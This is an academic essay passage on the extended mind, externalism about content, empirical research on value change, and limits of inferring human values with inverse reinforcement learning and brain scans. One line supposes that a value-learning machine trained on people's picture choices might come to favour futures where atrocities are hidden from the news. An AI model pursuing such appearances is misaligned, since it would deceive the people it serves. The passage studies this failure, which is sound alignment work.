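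Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the notebook is supposed to be part of a larger system that thinks, not to think by itself. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, although it is part of an animal that does. He and Chalmers never said that just any connection to a thinking system was enough to make something part of it. To show that conventional words needn't be a problem, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages of text to read later. We would surely count these pictures as part of the Martians' memory, even though they are only pictures of conventional symbols.

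Clark seems to be right that he and Chalmers did not commit the simple fallacy. But Adams and Aizawa's objection is stronger for values than for addresses. An address only needs to be available when someone needs it, while caring involves noticing things and having feelings about them, and a notebook does neither. A defender of the extended mind can answer that no single neuron cares about salmon either. So the notebook could still be part of a value, but the argument from Otto doesn't show that it is.

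Gertler agrees that Otto's notebook is on a par with ordinary memory, but concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind. On her view, the mind includes only mental states and processes that are currently occurring. The notebook affects where Otto walks only by making him think of 53rd Street, and he would walk the same way if he had that thought for some other reason. Since a value is a lasting attitude, Gertler's view implies that Mara's concern for the salmon isn't strictly in her mind while she sleeps, even if it is entirely in her brain.

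Clark and Chalmers object that a view like this would reduce the self to a bundle of passing states with little to hold it together. Gertler answers that the states could belong together because they have a common source, just as cars from one factory form a group although the factory is not a car. A common source may explain why a series of thoughts are all Mara's. But when her friends say they know what she values, they aren't talking about what is on her mind at the moment.

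### Is burning a notebook like damaging a brain?

Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (2007), argues that changing a person's brain isn't especially troubling just because the change is internal. His "ethical parity principle" has two versions. The strong version is that the mind extends into the world, so altering the external things someone thinks with is as serious as altering their brain, other things being equal. The weak version, which doesn't require an extended mind, is that altering external things is as serious as altering the brain to the extent that our reasons for worrying about altering the brain also apply to them.

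Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, accepts the weak version but points out that the strong one rests on a hidden premise, which he thinks is false, that everything contributing to a mind has the same moral standing. Otto's notebook matters only because of what it does for Otto, who matters in his own right. Heinrichs also thinks it is generally worse to take away something irreplaceable. Otto could replace his notebook with photographs or, like the hero of the film *Memento*, with tattoos. But an irreplaceable hearing implant fitted in childhood would deserve as much protection as a natural ear. Damaging someone's brain also violates their body, which burning a notebook does not.

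*The Extended Mind, Ethical Parity and the Replaceability Criterion* (2018), a blog post on Heinrichs's argument, warns against putting too much weight on whether a thing can be replaced. Destroying parts of a brain would still seem wrong even if surgeons could easily replace those parts. The post suggests asking whether we value a thing for itself, like a family pet, or only for its use, like a fork.

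Heinrichs is probably right about notebooks in general, but a new notebook would not bring back what was written in the old one. If Mara had lost her memory and someone burned her only record of what she cared about, she might never recover it. Changing the record could be even worse. If a dam company's agent secretly altered the entry to say that she had always wanted the dam, she might work against what she cared about without knowing it. That risk is one reason not to tamper with her brain, and it applies equally to the notebook.

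Levy's critics Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions in the brain bypass a person's own reasoning and leave them with less control. Levy replies that an intervention's effects on the person matter, not its means. The forged entry supports him, because it would bypass Mara's reasoning as thoroughly as an electrode could.

Giving such objects special protection would first require identifying them. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), discuss a proposal that only Otto should be allowed to read records that are part of his mind. They point out that a company storing his files could identify those records only by watching how he used them, which would invade the privacy the proposal is meant to protect.

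### Priorities that the brain does not report

One argument in discussions of AI alignment is that the rest of the body has values as well as the brain. The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, fights infections and destroys cells that might become cancers. The brain doesn't represent most of this activity, which is why anatomists had to dissect corpses to find out how bodies work. If we can infer what people prefer from what they do, the argument goes, we can do the same for their bodies. A person's preferences may also conflict with those of her body. A girl with anorexia may say that she doesn't want to eat while her heart and blood chemistry show that she urgently needs food. An AI system that served only her stated preferences could help her starve.

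The example shows that what people say they want is a poor guide to what is good for them, but it doesn't show that the girl's heart values anything. Organs have preferences only in the weak sense that a thermostat prefers a room to be at 20 degrees, and in that sense many machines have preferences too.

An immune response has a biological function, but that doesn't make it about something in the way a desire is. On Millikan's theory, biological functions can give inner states their content, but the heart has a function too, and it doesn't want blood to circulate. Mara can weigh her concern for the salmon against other things, act on it in new ways when she learns something, and feel relief when the fish return. An immune system adapts to what it meets, but it can't respond to an explanation that a transplanted kidney is there to help. Doctors who suppress a patient's immune system to protect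 the new kidney are not overriding any of the patient's values.

Otto's conditions also give no reason to count the body's defences against cancer as part of a person's values. The information in Otto's notebook is available to his conscious thinking, and he accepted it when he wrote it down, whereas most people have never heard of the processes that protect them from cancer. The gut is a harder case because it has several hundred million nerve cells of its own and can learn in simple ways, but being able to learn doesn't mean it can care about anything.

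There is a better argument for including the body. Fear for someone is part of caring about them, and a racing heart and a tight stomach may be part of fear. If so, these changes in Mara's body are part of her concern for the salmon, even though her heart itself doesn't care about anything. Adams and Aizawa's question applies here too, since the bodily changes might only cause the fear or result from it.

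### What a brain scan would leave out

If the body had its own values, a brain scan would miss most of them, and we would also need to study the immune system and the gut. If organs have functions but no values, the scan would miss facts about Mara's health but none of her values. If bodily feelings are part of caring, the scan would show how her brain produces and registers those feelings but miss what happens in the rest of her body.

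With notebooks and institutions, the answer depends on whether they are parts of values or only supports for them. Let *T* stand for all the outside things that meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. If they are right, and if their argument extends from beliefs to values, then:

*V* = *g*(*B*, *T*)

A brain scan of Mara after her memory loss would show that she trusts her notebook and acts on what it says, but we would have to read the notebook to find out about the salmon. To learn Jonah's values, we might need to study the monastery's rule and how he lives by it. If Adams and Aizawa are right, scans would capture all of Mara's and Jonah's values but not what sustains them, so a scan could still mislead us about what Jonah would do if the monastery closed.

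Adding *T* doesn't settle the dispute about content externalism. Mara and her twin would write the same words in their notebooks, so we still couldn't tell from a scan and a notebook together which kind of fish either woman wanted to save.

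## Whether surroundings shape values that were not there before

A scan of Mara's brain and body, together with every notebook she relies on, might show everything she values today but not whether she will ever care about the town downstream, because that depends on whether the dam company arrives. On one view, people form many of their values this way, in response to things they encounter, and do not hold those values in a hidden form before then.

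This view is compatible with the brain-alone formula. If we write *t* for today and *t* + 1 for some later date, then:

*B*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*B*(*t*), *E*(*t*))

*V*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*B*(*t* + 1))

Here *f* is the process by which a brain changes as it meets its surroundings.

### A toe, a rabbit and a brain

One argument about AI alignment starts with a rainforest where people live among many other species. An engineer wants to add an AI that will do good and is powerful enough to decide the forest's future. She doesn't know how to weigh one species against another, or whether welfare is the right thing to measure. So she plans to examine some part of the forest, extract an answer from it, and build an AI that acts on the answer. Inferring a person's values from their behaviour is one version of this plan.

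Suppose the engineer examines one person's toe. She could study it for ages and place it in all kinds of simulated surroundings, but nobody would trust the result, because even the cleverest methods can't extract information that the toe doesn't contain. A rabbit hardly seems better, even if she simulates what it would do with more time to think, or how its descendants would evolve.

Many people think the plan could work if she chooses a human brain instead. But if the information is in an adult's brain, it might also be in a strand of DNA, an embryo or a child's brain, since each of these can lead to the next. We could also ask why she should examine one brain rather than a whole society. Whichever region she picks, the future of the entire forest will depend on how matter happens to be arranged there. She therefore needs to explain how the relevant information came to be inside that region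 and not outside it.

Brains store what people learn, and a brain injury can change what someone cares about, while losing a toe usually doesn't. This explains why a brain is a better place than a toe to look for someone's values, but not why it should already contain what that person will value later. The argument here relies on introspection. Someone who looks back on her life may find that her aims have changed at every level, and that much of what changed them was still outside her head when she was young. This is conjecture, since people can't observe how their own aims form.

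The rainforest example also combines two questions. Even with a complete record of Mara's values, the engineer might not know how to weigh rabbits against trees, but that would be a gap in Mara's ethics, not in the record. The argument is more relevant here as a challenge to the idea that a brain contains its owner's future values.

One reply is that a sufficiently advanced AI might infer a lot about human life from even a toe, just as it might discover general relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. The problem would then be too much information, with nothing to show which inferences the AI should act on. This reply may be right about what people have in common. A toe contains a copy of its owner's genes, for instance. But Mara's toe would probably be much the same if she had grown up in the desert and come to care about tortoises.

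Another reply is to let the AI work out what wise people would conclude about these questions. Critics answer that this doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that human judgement is the right place to look for answers. They add that any solution will involve an assumption like this, because humans build the AI, and that it is better to make the assumption deliberately.

The boundary between a person and their surroundings is also unclear. Someone who spent a few weeks in an absent colleague's room felt he was learning from the colleague, because it was full of the colleague's systems and tools. The engineer could find evidence about people in their rooms, but a room mostly reflects values its owner already has, and the argument is about values that nobody has formed yet.

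### Simulating the missing encounters

Perhaps an AI could predict what Mara will meet, simulate her brain together with the river, the town and the dam company, and see what she comes to care about. In that case, her brain today determines a function from possible histories to later values, and the world determines which history happens. This resembles Chalmers's account of narrow content, in which the brain fixes a table and the thinker's position selects a row. But Mara's position selects a row without changing anything inside her, whereas each possible history would leave her with a different brain.

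The argument's main point still holds under this reply, because the simulation needs facts about the river and the town that aren't in Mara's brain. But the point becomes less worrying, since an observer could collect those facts.

How much the missing facts matter depends on how much Mara's values would vary across the lives open to her. If nearly all of those lives would lead her to the same values, a scan of her brain today would be almost enough to predict them. But if her values depend on whether rain keeps her at home on the day the campaigners visit, there may be no single answer to what she will come to value. Someone would then have to decide which of her possible lives to simulate, and that choice would partly determine the result.

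Some theories imply that the variation should be large. In a speculative post on how the brain produces values, the researcher Beren argues that innate drives such as hunger give clear direction only until people satisfy them. After that, people take most of their goals from language and culture, and often change their values after a conversation or reading about a new worldview.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that goals and the categories people use to understand the world develop together as people interact with their surroundings. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route as the same. Once she also wants coffee on the way, she has a reason to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. If this proposal is right, it may be a mistake to look in people's brains for preferences about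 distinctions they have never had a reason to draw.

### Preferences that depend on past choices

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. They offered people pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet had a good chance of a small prize and the other had a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If these people had been reporting a ranking they already had, choosing and pricing should have given the same order. Many psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one.

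In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept that preferences are constructed, and say that people construct them from their reasons and values. This limits what preference reversals can show. A person may give inconsistent answers about bets because she has never thought about how to trade probability against money, while her concern for her daughter stays the same.

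Other experiments examine how people learn what to prefer. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023), Anlló, Bavard and colleagues tested 561 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Morocco and Chile. Participants saw eight abstract symbols in four fixed pairs and learned by trial and error which symbol in each pair was better. The better symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. Participants chose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair.

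The researchers then rearranged the pairs and stopped showing the results. In one new pair, a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points appeared beside a symbol with a 75% chance of 1 point. The first was worth more on average (2.5 points versus 0.75), but it had been the worse symbol in its old pair, while the second had been the better one in its old pair. Participants chose the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This medium-sized effect (*d* = −0.5, or half a standard deviation below chance) appeared in every country. When the researchers described the same two options in numbers, participants chose the more valuable one 60% of the time.

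A common explanation is that people learn how good something is compared with the alternatives around it. The six experiments in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* support this. People valued options from a narrow range of rewards similarly to options from a wide range, even though the actual rewards were very different.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, suggest a simpler explanation, that people come to favour an option because they have chosen it repeatedly. In some of their tasks, two symbols both paid out 70% of the time, but one appeared beside a symbol that paid out 50% of the time and the other beside one that paid out 20% of the time. People are likely to choose the 70% symbol more consistently when it appears beside the 20% one, because the difference is easier to see,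 and on this account the repetition itself then makes them favour it. Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed data from another 350. A model that combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices fitted the data better than all the alternatives they tried, including several in which people rescale rewards.

If Wagner and colleagues are right, some of what looks like preference is closer to habit. On either explanation, though, the participants presumably wanted points or money throughout, and their surroundings affected which symbol they thought was a good way to get them. These experiments are therefore good evidence that past surroundings shape people's choices, but weak evidence about what people value for its own sake.

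### Police trainees, students and migrants

Most research on lasting values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which distinguishes ten broad values, including security, tradition, power, benevolence and self-direction (independence in thought and action). In these studies, people typically rate how important each value is in their lives, or how much they resemble someone who holds it. To find out whether surroundings change these values, researchers have to separate the effects of new surroundings from the reasons people chose them.

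Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, tried to do this with three groups. The first was a class of police trainees in England, 39 of whom answered the questionnaire in their second week and again nine months later. In the second week, they already cared more about conformity and power, and less about self-direction, than 912 other British people of similar ages. The difference was small, accounting for about 7% of the variance. (The paper labels its effect sizes *d*, but they match its test statistics only as shares of variance.) Nine months later, after the trainees had helped make arrests and spent time in places such as prisons, none of these three values had changed significantly.

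Bardi and colleagues followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from their first year to their third. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did, and on average neither group moved further toward the values typical of its subject. A separate group of 107 prospective students already showed the same differences eight to eleven months before starting university. But psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more, though they might have considered management because their values had already changed.

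The third group consisted of 151 Polish migrants, who answered within three months of arriving in Britain and again nine and eighteen months later. The importance they gave to self-direction rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and the importance they gave to power by a little over a quarter. The overall difference between their values and those of British people of similar ages fell from 31% of the variance to 16%. By the end they valued self-direction more than the British did, so they had not simply copied their neighbours.

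Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when most of a person's life changes. A police officer who loves independence can still pursue it in hobbies, but a migrant has a new job, new friends, a new language and new public services all at once. This is plausible, though three groups are too few to establish it, and the police group had only 39 people.

The Polish study also has no measurements from before the move. As part of the Finnish INPRES project, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues measured the values of 145 people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland, about nineteen months apart. Security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) became more important to them, while power and achievement became less important. But individuals changed in very different ways, and any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2% of their variance.

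So power became less important to the migrants in Finland and more important to those in Britain. The two countries may have affected people differently. Or moving may make people care less about power for a while, and the Polish migrants' concern for it may already have been returning when the study began. On arrival, they valued power much less than Poles or Britons of their age. Bardi and colleagues think this is because people who value power less are more likely to migrate. Without measurements from before the move, we can't tell which explanation is right.

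Some evidence suggests that the change is temporary. According to *The New State That We Are Building*, a paper on authoritarianism that reviews this research, a two-year follow-up to one migration study found that values had returned to their pre-move levels.

Studies that compare different people at a single time are harder to interpret. Rudnev (2014), in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, finds that migrants' values are related to those common both where they live and where they were born, and concludes that values probably change after migration. But some of this pattern would also appear if people tend to move to countries that already suit them. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation*, which uses more recent European data and faces the same difficulty, finds that immigrants still put more weight than natives on conservation (security, conformity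 and tradition).

People's values also change when they don't move. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people for eight years, starting when they were in their twenties. The correlation between people's values at the start and four years later averaged 0.69, and it rose to 0.77 over the next four years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place relative to the others. Young adults therefore mostly kept their relative positions, and did so more as they got older. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* used German surveys from 1999 to 2017 and found that about 45% of the variation in people's answers came from changes within individuals, but differences between individuals' long-term trends explained only about 5%. Much of the remaining variation could be temporary ups and downs or measurement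 error.

All of these studies measure very general priorities, and surroundings may matter more for particular ones. Nobody can love a particular child before knowing that the child exists, and Mara could come to care about the town downstream without changing how she rates benevolence. She would care about this town for its own sake, and we could not have learned that from her benevolence score, even if she had always had a general concern for others that only needed an object.

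### How much is there from birth

The question about embryos and DNA is partly about heredity. Researchers study heredity by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Unlike Mara's duplicates, these twins are not exact copies. If identical twins resemble each other much more than fraternal twins do, genes probably explain part of the differences between people. Heritability is the share of those differences that genes explain in a given population.

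Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, note that earlier twin studies found that some of the same genetic differences affect both values and personality. They also found that people's genetic scores for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, were related to their values across Schwartz's whole scheme.

Figures for character give a rough idea of what to expect for values. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* compared 423 identical twin pairs with 408 fraternal pairs.

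| Character trait | Genes | Surroundings the twins had in common | Other influences, including errors of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directedness | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| Cooperativeness | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Self-transcendence | 40% | 11% | 49% |

These traits differ from Schwartz's values, although some of the names are similar. The twins were also young, and shared surroundings usually explain less in adults. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave something to later generations, describes the effect of shared surroundings on most adult traits as modest. But identical twins who grew up together still differ, so surroundings may matter a good deal through things that happen to one twin and not the other.

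If values are at all like these traits, a person's DNA contains some information about what they will value but leaves much of it undetermined. Heritability describes differences across a population, so a figure of 40% for self-transcendence does not mean that genes produce 40% of any one person's self-transcendence. It also doesn't measure how much an adult's values can still change, since surroundings may shape values early and then stop.

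### Changed values and changed circumstances

Studies of value change often fail to distinguish a change in a person's values from a change in circumstances that those values already take into account. Suppose Mara prefers hot tea in winter and iced tea in summer. Her preferences haven't changed between January and July, because she has had the same weather-dependent preference all along. If she stops liking tea altogether, her preferences have changed.

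Let *x* be something a person could have, *e* her present circumstances, and *u* how much she values *x* in those circumstances. If her values are sensitive to circumstances but don't change, one function describes her throughout her life:

*u*(*x*, *e*)

If her values change, we need a different function at different times:

*u*ₜ(*x*, *e*)

In the first case, a value that appears only in new circumstances was in a sense already there, so a scan of Mara's brain in January might show how she would feel about iced tea in July. In the second case, the scan might show at most how she tends to change.

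We can tell the cases apart by putting people back in their old circumstances. If one function describes them, their old answers should return, and if they have changed, their new answers should last. This test works only if *e* means present circumstances. If *e* could include a person's whole history, a single function could describe any change, and the distinction would disappear.

Preference reversals look like the first case. The same person ranks options one way when choosing and another way when naming prices, and could probably switch between the two rankings repeatedly. The experiments with symbols are closer to the second case, at least on a small scale. Everyone faced the same new pair, so the preference for the less valuable symbol must have come from what participants had learned earlier.

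*Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* reports that Finnish adolescents rated security as more important on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than adolescents had before. In two later samples, the ratings fell back towards the earlier level. This is what we would expect if people have a lasting concern for safety that shows more when they feel threatened. But the study compared similar groups instead of following the same adolescents, which Bardi and Goodwin, in *Dual Route to value change*, consider a weaker design, though still of some use.

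The follow-up of migrants is harder to classify, because they were still living in their new country when their values went back. If the relevant circumstance was the country, the migrants had changed twice. If it was the upheaval of moving, that upheaval had ended, and a single function from circumstances to values could explain both the original shift and the return.

People who move back home would make a better test. In the Polish study, 40 of the people who answered the last survey had already returned to Poland. Bardi and colleagues left them out because they wanted to know how life in Britain affected people who stayed. But those 40 could have shown whether values acquired in Britain last after the move home.

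Repeated measurements can also help show what leads to what. Ohana, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents*, surveyed 180 young immigrants to Israel from the former Soviet Union four times over two years. They examined whether the adolescents' behaviour predicted later changes in their values, and vice versa. This design can show that a change in behaviour came before a change in values, but not whether the new values would last if the adolescents returned to their old circumstances.

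### Why none of this tests Twin Earth

Content externalists can't use this research against the brain-alone formula, because every study here compares people with different brains, or the same people after their brains have had time to change. Even identical twins share only their genes, not the exact arrangement of their brains. Testing the formula would require exact duplicates, like the imaginary Mara and her twin.

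Even if the two women were real, studying them wouldn't help, because they would answer every questionnaire identically. Researchers would record the same concern for nature in both, without learning which fish either had in mind.

Ratings can hide differences in the content of people's values. One question in the Polish study describes someone who thinks it important to protect the weak in society. A migrant might give the same answer in her first month in Britain and eighteen months later, but be thinking of Polish society the first time and British society the second. Her value would appear stable, although the people she wanted to protect had changed.

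## What a machine can learn about values from the person alone

A questionnaire could not show which fish Mara and her twin have in mind, but a machine might have better evidence, such as a record of everything Mara has done or a perfect scan of her working brain. Philosophers have asked since the 1970s what an interpreter could learn from such evidence, a project Davidson called radical interpretation. The interpreter starts without knowing what a person believes, wants or means, and has to work out all three together.

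### Karl and his interpreters

Davidson's interpreter can observe what people do and say and what is happening around them, but not what is inside their heads. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson argued that the interpreter will succeed only if she often takes people's beliefs to be about whatever she thinks causes them. She therefore relies on their surroundings at every step.

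In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter far more information about the person, whom he calls Karl. She knows how Karl moves, what light, sound and chemicals reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, and his physical history. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He wants to know what makes it true that Karl wants something, not how anyone would find out in practice.

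Lewis assumes that two Karls who matched in all these physical facts could not differ in what they wanted. Content externalists could agree if the facts covered all of Karl's surroundings, but Lewis's list covers only Karl, his past and what passes between him and the world. Mara and her twin could match in all of this if they had lived parallel lives, because the same light would have reached their eyes from two different kinds of fish. Lewis's interpreter would then have to attribute the same desires to both women.

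Lewis seems to have been content with this. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he explains that he is looking for the beliefs and desires "in the head" that govern behaviour. If the city that Kripke's Pierre had heard of as "Londres" had been Bristol, and nothing in his head had been different, we would have said that he thought Bristol was pretty. Lewis thinks the interpretation should still stay the same. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls this the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows.

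Yet Lewis also decided he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He gives the example of a mass-produced calculator. In every working copy, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494. In one faulty copy, the same state no longer has its usual effects, but Lewis thinks it still stores that number because it does so in other calculators of that model. Similarly, one of Karl's brain states might be a desire for fame because of what such states normally do in other people. If so, a machine would need to study other people's brains to interpret Mara's, even if it only had to learn the desires in her head.

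### The same actions, different values

Machines that learn values usually start from behaviour, as Davidson's interpreter does. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Programmers often assume that people choose whatever scores highest, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting too little weight on the future. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a program could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational the person was.

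They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which stands for everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. Together these produce her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, any reward function fits the policy if we combine it with a suitable planner.

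The most striking example reverses two signs. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Suppose *R* gives high scores to outcomes in which the salmon survive, and *p* is a fairly sensible way of pursuing goals. This pair describes Mara as we know her. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the salmon to die out but is so bad at getting what she wants that she protects them at every opportunity. Both descriptions predict the same actions, as does a third in which Mara wants nothing and simply acts this way.

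When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so reversing two signs makes a description only slightly more complex. The description in which Mara wants nothing is probably simpler than the true one. A realistic description has to record how strongly each bias affects her, and the details can be intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

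Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a machine would need some too. Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl are good candidates. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This rules out the reversed Mara, whose desires would be reasons against almost everything she did. Another is that Karl should, roughly, desire what we would desire in his place, allowing for how his upbringing may have shaped his tastes, such as whether he likes raw eel.

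A brain scan might provide further evidence by showing that Mara feels relief when the fish return and fear when the river is low. To use this evidence, the machine would have to assume that people usually feel relief when they get what they want. That is also a normative assumption, but it is easy to accept, since feelings like these seem to be part of caring.

Some ambiguity remains even if the program knows how a person makes decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "potential" that depends on the situation. For instance, a program could not tell whether Mara gets a small reward for stepping onto a bridge and an equal penalty for stepping off it, because the two cancel out on every route. Observing her in enough different environments can remove this ambiguity, but it can't distinguish Mara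 from her reversed version.

If the program assumes the wrong decision model, it may not detect the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that one standard model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Under that model, the program will always find a reward function that fits such a policy, but the function may not be the person's own.

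An agent's behaviour may also not reveal what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' blood pressure and their scores on a measure of health. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the observations. Under one, these patients would average 0.2 on the health measure with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second, so the second is better. Under the other, they would average 0.8 and 0.4, so the first is better. We can't tell from the system's past behaviour which model it relies on, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

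A good enough scan could answer that question, because whichever model the system relies on is inside the system. With the right assumptions, a scan might also show whether Mara wants the salmon to live or die. But neither the scan nor those assumptions would show which kind of fish she means by "salmon".

### A perfect scan and two kinds of fish

Suppose a machine can read brains perfectly. It has Mara's scan but no information about which planet she lives on, and it assigns each planet a probability of 50%. A disease threatens both kinds of fish, and there is time to make only one of three vaccines. The first would save only the Earth lineage, the second would save only the other lineage, and the third would give each lineage an 80% chance of surviving. The machine scores 1 if the fish that the scanned woman cares about survive and 0 otherwise.

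| Vaccine | If she lives on Earth | If she lives on the twin's planet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the Earth lineage | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| For the other lineage | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broad | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The machine should choose the broad vaccine, which scores 0.8 on average. If it knew where she lived, it could choose the right vaccine every time and score 1. Knowing her location would therefore raise the average score by 0.2. A more detailed brain scan wouldn't raise it at all, because her twin's brain would match the scan in every detail.

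More generally, let *q* be the probability that she lives on Earth, and let *c* be the score of the compromise on either planet. Then:

value of knowing her location = 1 − max(*q*, 1 − *q*, *c*)

If the best compromise scored only 0.4, the machine would do better to guess, and knowing her location would raise its expected score by 0.5. If it was already 95% sure that she lived on Earth, it would choose the vaccine for the Earth lineage, and certainty would add only 0.05. So how much content externalism hinders a value learner depends on how uncertain it is about the person's surroundings and whether a good compromise is available.

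Sometimes a learner has no basis for assigning odds. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) address this case in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They consider every reward function that fits the evidence, calculate the most each option could fall short of the best one, and choose the option for which this shortfall is smallest. Here the broad vaccine could fall short by at most 0.2, and each of the others by up to 1. Because this method doesn't use the odds, it would still choose the broad vaccine if the machine was 95% sure that the woman lived on Earth.

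Lazzati and Metelli say that most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the evidence and treat it as the true one. In the salmon case, this would mean choosing a lineage arbitrarily and acting as if the choice were certain. They also prove that when the aim is to produce a reward function instead of a decision, the safest choice may be a function that the evidence rules out. A machine that knew only the scan might do best to report that the woman values both lineages equally, although neither Mara nor her twin does.

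Content internalists can accept these numbers. They would say that the machine knows what the woman wants, because it knows the function that the twins share (their narrow content), and lacks only an ordinary fact about where she is. Similarly, someone who agrees to buy a friend's favourite newspaper might know what the friend wants but not which shop sells it. Content externalists would say that the machine doesn't yet know what the woman wants. This disagreement matters less than the table to anyone building the machine, because on either view the machine has to find out where she lives before it can be sure of helping her.

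### Three ways to fill in a thought log

Chalmers proposes building thought logging systems, which would list an AI system's goals, beliefs and other attitudes as they change. While a system played chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks this will take decades, but AI systems are a better place to start than people because we can know almost everything about the computations inside them.

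Existing methods already depend on facts from outside the system. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a neural network on the board game Othello and looked for the activity that represented a black piece on a particular square. They trained a second program, called a probe, to detect the piece from the network's activity, which required knowing what was on the board. When they altered the activity, the network made moves that suited the board the altered activity represented. Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious how to extend this method from beliefs to goals. Researchers can't check a system's goals as simply as they can check what is on a board.

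In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argue that what an AI system's states are about depends on things outside it. They imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network scored her 550. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and every calculation it made about her. None of this explains why "550" is about her creditworthiness rather than, say, her taste in films. The programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and Cappelen and Dever look to this history for an explanation.

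If they are right, a log based only on a system's internal workings would leave something out. One of three responses Chalmers considers is to give the logging system facts about the environment as well. For Mara, this would produce an entry such as "wants fish of the Earth lineage to survive". But we may not know in advance which facts matter, and some may be unavailable.

Another response is to log only narrow content. Mara and her twin would then have identical logs, and both logs would be correct. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes. It would probably be enough to predict that Mara will join the campaign against the dam, but a machine would still have to find out which fish she cares about in order to save them.

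The intermediate response uses environmental facts where they are available and descriptions where they are not. Chalmers gives the example of writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", which usually loses little explanatory power. Mara's entry might mention "the silver fish that spawn in the river near here", which would explain most of what she does. But after the secret restocking, the description would fit the new fish, and a machine that relied on it would protect fish she doesn't care about. A better description would mention the fish that had spawned there throughout her life, but whoever wrote it would have to know that she cared about the original lineage.

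### What the pointers point to

A description can also fit nothing at all. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He treats a person as modelling the world with variables for things she infers but can't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Her values depend on those variables. But she wants other people really to be happy, not just to look happy to her, so a machine that served only her estimates would fail her. A machine that learned from her choices between pictures of possible futures might come to prefer futures in which atrocities stayed out of the news.

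The machine therefore has to work out what each variable corresponds to in the real world, if anything. Wentworth thinks this is possible for "tree". Trees form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different view of the world could recognise the pattern. It isn't possible for "ghost". Someone might want the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, but a machine could do nothing to make them so. It will make bad predictions if it uses her model of the world, but a better model may not include the thing she cares about.

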